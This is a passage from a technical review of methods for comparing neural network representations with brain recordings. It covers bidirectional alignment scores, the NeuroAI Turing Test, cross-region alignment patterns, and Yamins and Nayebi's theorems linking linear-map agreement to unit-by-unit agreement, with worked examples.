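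Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) reported the 12 per cent figure in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They also raised it without using any neural data, by training ResNet-50 networks with a penalty that made the variance of one layer's principal components fall off more steeply, which concentrated the layer's activity in fewer dimensions. With the penalty, 168 IT sites explained 29 per cent of the variance in the network's units, up from 12 per cent.

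Kostousov and colleagues call the drop in prediction from model features to neurons modest. But they also report that the harmonic mean of the two directions rose from about 20 to 31 per cent, which, together with the other figures, implies that the variance explained in the neurons fell from around 50 per cent or more to about 33 per cent.

A network with fewer dimensions is easier to predict from almost any rich recording. In the extreme case, recordings from visual cortex would easily predict a network whose units all tracked a picture's brightness, though it would be a poor model of vision. Topographic networks are trained to make nearby units respond alike, which makes units more correlated and probably reduces the layer's dimensionality. Their high scores therefore might not reflect a better match to the brain's features. A fair control would be a network with the same eigenvalues but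 no spatial objective.

Scores in the usual direction, from model to brain, can favour networks with many dimensions. Using both directions at least penalises networks with too many dimensions as well as those with too few. However, Thobani and colleagues correct for noise only in the voxels they predict, not in those they use as predictors, so features that depend on weak fMRI signals will look absent from the brain.

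### As similar as another brain

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) turns the comparison between individuals into a general standard. A machine passes Turing's original test if people can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's. The NeuroAI Turing Test applies the same requirement to a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

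To compare representations, researchers choose a measure and calculate the distance between every pair of individuals, then between the model and every individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances aren't systematically larger. Feather and colleagues recommend the strictest suitable mapping class, citing the work on inter-animal transforms.

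By this standard, models have little room to improve on some popular benchmarks. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 per cent of the similarity between individuals for macaque IT, for mouse visual cortex and for some human fMRI data. Without this comparison, researchers might keep trying to improve scores that are already about as high as another brain's. In the dorsomedial frontal cortex of primates, by contrast, the best models score far below the similarity between individuals.

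Comparisons between brains can also change the interpretation of a result. Malhotra and Bowers found that linear scores in IT fell by more than half when the network received a picture with the wrong background. Feather and colleagues object that IT itself encodes properties unrelated to an object's category. The score might fall just as much if one macaque's IT were used to predict another's and the first animal had seen the wrong backgrounds. This experiment would show how much of the fall is specific to networks.

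A small experiment makes the statistical part of the test too easy to pass. With two macaques, there are at most two distances between animals, one for each direction, and two between the model and an animal. These four distances can be split into two groups of two in only six ways, so the smallest one-sided p-value in a permutation test is 1/6, or about 0.17. No model could fail at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the decision would depend entirely on comparing the averages.

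Noisy recordings also lower the standard that another brain sets. In the fMRI data that Höfling and colleagues used, from ten people watching short videos, the best networks predicted a person's responses in almost every region at least as well as another person's brain did. A network can predict better because its features contain no measurement noise, whereas the other person's fMRI responses do. When the researchers used the average of the other nine people's responses as the predictor, the standard rose substantially. They suggest that this average may be a more meaningful target.

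### Patterns across brain regions

Höfling and colleagues also compare a network with regions other than the one it is supposed to model. They reason that a good model of V1 should not predict higher visual areas as well as it predicts V1, because V1 itself doesn't. They measure how similar each region in one person is to each of the 19 visual regions in another person. These 19 scores are the region's alignment pattern. They then calculate the same scores for a network layer and correlate the two patterns.

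The table gives an invented example with three regions.

| Source | V1 | V4 | Face area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 in another brain | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.997 |
| Network B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.40 |

The two networks are tied as models of V1, but only network A resembles V1 in its relation to the other regions.

In the real data, each region's pattern was highly consistent from person to person. For six regions, including V1, V2 and V3, it also resembled the pattern of anatomical connections measured in 1,065 other people. No network matched the brain's patterns as well as another brain did. The V-JEPA 2 family of video networks had the highest overall scores but matched the patterns of most regions poorly. Requiring a network to be among the best on both the ordinary score and the pattern left far fewer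 candidates for most regions.

Höfling and colleagues based these main results on RSA because the linear scores were already as high as those from another brain. With linear regression, V-JEPA networks, unlike real V1, predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well. Noise may explain part of this difference. Faint signals in V1 that could help predict a higher area may be lost in the fMRI noise, while a regression from a network can amplify equally faint features. Adding realistic noise to the network's features before the comparison would test this.

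### Which parts of the response are recovered?

*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* examines what a prediction captures within a single region. It treats each response as a point in a space with one axis per voxel. Eight people saw 515 photographs at least three times each, and the researchers repeatedly divided the repetitions into halves and predicted one half from the other. This identified the directions in the space that carry a repeatable signal. The researchers weighted each direction according to how reliably it could be predicted. In early and intermediate visual areas, three directions accounted for 89 per cent of the total weight on average.

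The researchers then predicted the same responses from another person's brain or from a network. The coverage of a repeatable direction, given by a unit vector u, is ‖Qᵀu‖², where the columns of the matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions along which the predictions vary. Coverage is 1 if the predictions can vary along u and 0 if u is perpendicular to every direction along which they vary. For predictions from another brain, coverage averaged 0.959 for the most repeatable direction and 0.868 over the ten most repeatable, with more repeatable directions given more weight.

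To see whether ordinary scores hide differences in coverage, the researchers found 29 cases in which a trained network and an untrained copy had almost the same prediction accuracy, so a linear score would not have distinguished them. They set a threshold at the 90th percentile of the coverage differences between equally accurate brains. In 23 of the 29 cases, the trained and untrained networks differed by more than this threshold, and in 21 of them the trained network had the higher coverage.

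Coverage shows that predictions vary along a direction, but they could vary there at the wrong times, so researchers need to report accuracy even when coverage is high. The directions also come from a linear fit, and a different mapping could recover others. Most rankings depend on choosing between trained networks with nearly equal scores, which is harder than telling a trained network from an untrained copy.

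## Does agreement up to a linear map imply agreement unit by unit?

Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, two networks that agree up to a linear map must also agree unit by unit. The main conditions are that both networks solve a hard task and have no more units than they need for it. Under these conditions, even if individual units matter, it makes no difference whether we compare the networks with linear regression, which ignores rotations of a network's features, or with soft matching, which doesn't.

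The proofs build on the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins set out in 2024. Under this principle, a harder task has fewer solutions among networks of a fixed size, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. This could explain why networks trained to recognise objects come to resemble visual cortex. Cao and Yamins argued for the principle informally, without defining difficulty mathematically.

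### Weak and strong alignment

The theorems compare the summed inputs of units, before the nonlinear function acts on them. Write z_A(x) for the list of summed inputs in a layer of network A when it receives stimulus *x*, and z_B(x) for the list in network B. The two layers have weak alignment if, for every stimulus,

z_B(x) = T z_A(x) + c

where *c* is a constant list and T is a matrix that loses no information, so that different lists in A always give different lists in B. This is an affine map, which means a linear map plus a constant.

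The layers have strong alignment if each unit in A has its own counterpart in B with the same summed input up to a constant factor. This factor can be any nonzero number for rectified linear units but must be 1 for softplus units.

The first theorem applies only to what Yamins and Nayebi call used axes, which are units whose nonlinearity matters for the task. A rectified linear unit sets negative inputs to zero, so its response has a kink at zero. The unit is used if the task's stimuli produce inputs on both sides of the kink and the next layer gives the unit's output a nonzero weight. If the summed input were always positive, a linear unit could replace it. A softplus unit, which has a smooth curve instead of a kink, counts as used if its input varies, the next layer uses its output, and other units don't make it redundant.

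### A rotation by 45 degrees

Suppose a layer of network A has two rectified linear units with summed inputs a and b. The matching layer of network B also has two, with summed inputs (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, which are A's inputs rotated by 45 degrees. Before the nonlinearity, the two layers agree perfectly up to a linear map. The table gives examples for three stimuli.

| A's summed inputs | B's summed inputs | A's outputs | B's outputs |
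|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 2.83, −1.41 | 3, 1 | 2.83, 0 |
| 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 | 2, 2 | 2.83, 0 |
| 1, 3 | 2.83, 1.41 | 1, 3 | 2.83, 1.41 |

A's outputs for the second stimulus lie halfway between its outputs for the other two, so any affine map from A to B must also predict a halfway value for B. For B's second unit, that value is 0.71, but the true output is 0.

Each unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of these outputs, so its summed input can have kinks only where a = 0 or b = 0 in network A, and only where a = −b or a = b in network B. An affine map can't move a kink, and one that loses no information can't remove it either. The two networks therefore can't agree linearly at the next layer if they use these units.

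The first theorem, the weak–strong equivalence theorem, reverses this argument. Suppose two networks, A and B, have weak alignment at two adjacent layers. Their kinks must then lie in the same places. Each used unit in A produces a kink wherever its summed input is zero, so some unit in B must have a summed input of zero for the same stimuli. Two affine functions that are zero on the same line or plane are multiples of each other, so the two units match up to scale. The proof requires stimuli that fill a continuous region around the kink, since isolated points have no kinks. For softplus units, Yamins and Nayebi match the curvature of the responses instead.

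### How many units must match?

To get a numerical bound from the theorem, Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by *m*, the fewest units that a network of the given architecture must use in the layer to solve the task to a chosen accuracy. If network A reaches that accuracy and its layer has *d* units, at least a fraction *m/d* of those units have a counterpart in network B.

For example, if a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires the network to use at least 600 of them, at least 60 per cent of the units must match. For an easy task that requires only 20, the guaranteed share is 2 per cent. The true share can be higher, because the theorem matches every used unit and a network may use more units than the task requires.

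Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate *m* for any real task. They expect *m/d* to be moderate or high in many trained networks, because the layers of a network like ResNet are narrow compared with the variety of images in ImageNet, and because language models keep improving as they grow. But this improvement doesn't rule out that fewer units could reach the same accuracy with better training. They suggest estimating *m/d* by narrowing a layer and retraining the network, or by removing units until performance drops.

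### From the last layer to the earlier ones

The first theorem takes agreement at two adjacent layers for granted. The second, the zippering theorem, gives a reason to expect such agreement. If two networks have weak alignment at the last layer compared, then under further conditions they have strong alignment at every earlier one. (Yamins and Nayebi took the name from the zippering effect behind Thobani and colleagues' activation-function mapping.)

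The proof works backwards from the last layer. In both networks, that layer's summed inputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Applying the affine map between the networks makes these sums equal, so the same function is built from two sets of nonlinear units. If that function can be built from such units in only one way, the two sets must match. The previous layers then agree, and the argument repeats one layer further back.

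One condition is that the last layers agree over a whole region of possible inputs. Correct answers on the task's own stimuli aren't enough. Consider the XOR problem, in which a network must output 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Two rectified linear units can solve it in either of these ways:

max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0)

max(a + b, 0) − 2 max(a + b − 1, 0)

Both formulas are correct for all four inputs. But the units in the first respond identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1), while those in the second respond differently to these two inputs and identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1). So no linear map can turn either set of responses into the other. The theorem doesn't cover this pair because the formulas give different values at points between the four inputs. At a = b = 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1.

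Training can produce this kind of difference. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit networks on XOR from random starting weights. The solutions fell into two families that computed different functions, and the similarities between stimuli in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. XOR is an easy task, so this variety is consistent with the contravariance principle. Still, two image classifiers that are each right 80 per cent of the time can make different mistakes, and the theorem doesn't apply to them in its exact form.

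Each layer must also be minimal, meaning that every unit contributes a kink or bend distinct from those of the other units in the layer. Rectified linear units need stricter conditions than softplus units, because two of them can receive different negative inputs and still give the same output.

Even minimal networks have exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi describe pairs of softplus networks, with two inputs, two layers of two units and one output, that compute the same function with different units. Each network has 15 parameters, and these exceptions require one weight to be exactly −1 and two to be exactly 0. Yamins and Nayebi prove that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of producing an exception of any kind. Training doesn't choose weights at random, and although they see no reason why it should favour the exceptions, they leave the question open.

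### When agreement is only approximate

Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions. If two networks approach weak alignment at two adjacent layers during training, the units that the task requires eventually match as closely as one likes. For a given pair of networks, if the errors in weak alignment are small, only a few units can be mismatched. But the bound on mismatched units contains a constant that nobody has calculated for a real architecture, so we don't yet know how small the errors must be to guarantee this.

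For the second theorem, let *e* be the error at the last layer and *d* the number of units in an earlier layer. Let θ be the required closeness of a match, where 1 is exact. For rectified linear units and a small enough *e*, the share of units that match is at least

1 − e²L² / [(1 − θ)² d]

where L is the factor by which the error can grow on the way back from the last layer. Suppose *e* is 0.1, θ is 0.9 and *d* is 1,000. If the error doesn't grow, L is 1 and at least 99.9 per cent of the units match. If it can triple at each of four steps, L is 81. The formula then gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

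The paper reports no new experiments, and its most direct evidence comes from Thobani and colleagues' copies of AlexNet. The summed inputs to units in one copy were nearly linear functions of those in another, but the units' outputs were much less so. Yamins and Nayebi interpret this gap as a sign that the networks use their nonlinearities. It is also evidence against a close match between units. If every unit had an exact counterpart, the outputs would agree too, because softplus gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Soft matching also predicted the same layer in another copy poorly. Even networks with the same architecture and training images therefore seem to fall well short of the theorem's ideal.

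The rotated network shows how high a linear score can be when no units match. If a and b are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a regression on A's outputs explains 82 per cent of the variance in B's first output and 57 per cent in its second. The average correlation is 0.83, even though the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the largest possible angle between two sets of perpendicular axes in a plane. For comparison, Gokce and colleagues' linear score for macaque spikes was 0.80.

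### Partial recordings

Even a perfect brain score wouldn't establish weak alignment, because the map must also lose no information, so that the neurons could predict the network's features. The 168 IT sites that Kostousov and colleagues used predicted a standard network's features poorly. With so few sites, this result can't show that the complete populations disagree, but it can't establish the agreement that the theorem requires either.

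Several other conditions are hard to meet in a brain. The first theorem assumes that a single set of weights joins two successive layers and that both systems have the same nonlinearity. Recordings from V4 and IT don't meet these conditions, because signals pass through other neurons between the recorded sites and also travel back from IT to V4. Voxels don't have the tuning of single neurons. An exact affine fit also means little when a layer has more units than the experiment has stimuli.

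Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the field stop searching for the right measure, because hard tasks make the loosest measures imply the strictest. Their own analysis of CKA and RSA limits this advice. Suppose two networks contain the same two kinds of unit, whose responses are uncorrelated and equally variable. Network A has M copies of the first kind and one of the second, and network B has one of the first and M of the second. Each kind of unit has a counterpart, and linear regression is perfect in both directions. But

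CKA = 2M/(M² + 1)

which is 0.20 when M is 10. RSA is also sensitive to duplicates. Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct unit once, at a standard scale, before using either measure.

This correction can't make up for kinds of neuron that the electrodes missed. Suppose a brain area consists of four equally large patches, each with its own unrelated pattern of similarities between stimuli. Recordings from an array that covers one patch would have an RSA score of 0.5 with the whole area, and recording more neurons from that patch wouldn't raise the score. Linear regression from a network that matches the whole area could still predict the recorded neurons perfectly.

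For transformers, it also matters where researchers take the features. Yamins and Nayebi extend the first theorem to the units inside each block, but not to the residual stream, the running total to which each block adds its result. Soft matching on the residual stream could therefore miss units that match elsewhere in the network.

### The same function with different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They analyse linear networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden responses are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. The output weights can compensate for any invertible linear change Q to the hidden responses, since W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ equals W₂W₁. The researchers could therefore arrange a network's hidden responses in the shape of an elephant without affecting its performance. Conversely, two networks can have the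 same hidden responses but compute different functions because their output weights differ.

Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden responses from another's. On average, R² was only slightly higher when the two networks computed the same function. It depended much more on whether the hidden layers carried information irrelevant to the task. Networks that carried such information predicted others well, even those with a different function, because their responses had more dimensions. Predictions in the opposite direction were poor.

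If a network solves the task with the smallest possible weights, or with the smallest combination of hidden responses and output weights, its hidden responses are unique up to rotation and reflection, so RSA gives a definite answer. Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to noise in the weights favours the latter solution. For example, a network with one hidden unit can reproduce its input with weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1. If each weight has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of their product is about 0.02 in the first case and 1.00 in the second. Brains may face similar pressure, since synaptic strengths fluctuate. Robustness to noisy inputs and good performance on new data don't narrow the choice of solution in this way.

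The two results are compatible because a linear network has no kinks, and so no used units for the first theorem to match. Even its smallest-weight solutions can be rotated freely. Nonlinear functions remove much of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues prove that, in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes can affect the hidden responses only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, or by reversing such changes, none of which is a general rotation. The features the function depends on remain present, up to scale for several common kinds of unit. But added features can dominate the similarities between stimuli, so two networks that compute the same function can look almost unrelated under RSA.

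These changes rely on spare units, which the zippering theorem rules out by assuming minimality. Braun and colleagues showed this in a rectified linear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They added units that had no effect on the output, or duplicated units and halved their output weights. This changed the similarities between the network's representations of the stimuli but left every output the same.

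How far the theorems apply to brains therefore depends largely on how many spare neurons brains have. Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. Simulations by Braun and colleagues offer some indirect support, since noise in the weights harmed the expanded networks more than the original ones. Duplicates did less harm than other additions because they averaged out some of the noise, so a brain might still benefit from keeping them. Duplicates wouldn't undermine the first theorem, which counts identical units once. Extra features that only the network has are a bigger problem, because an ordinary linear score doesn't reveal them. Predicting the network from the brain, as Thobani and colleagues recommend, could reveal them if the electrodes sampled the area well enough.
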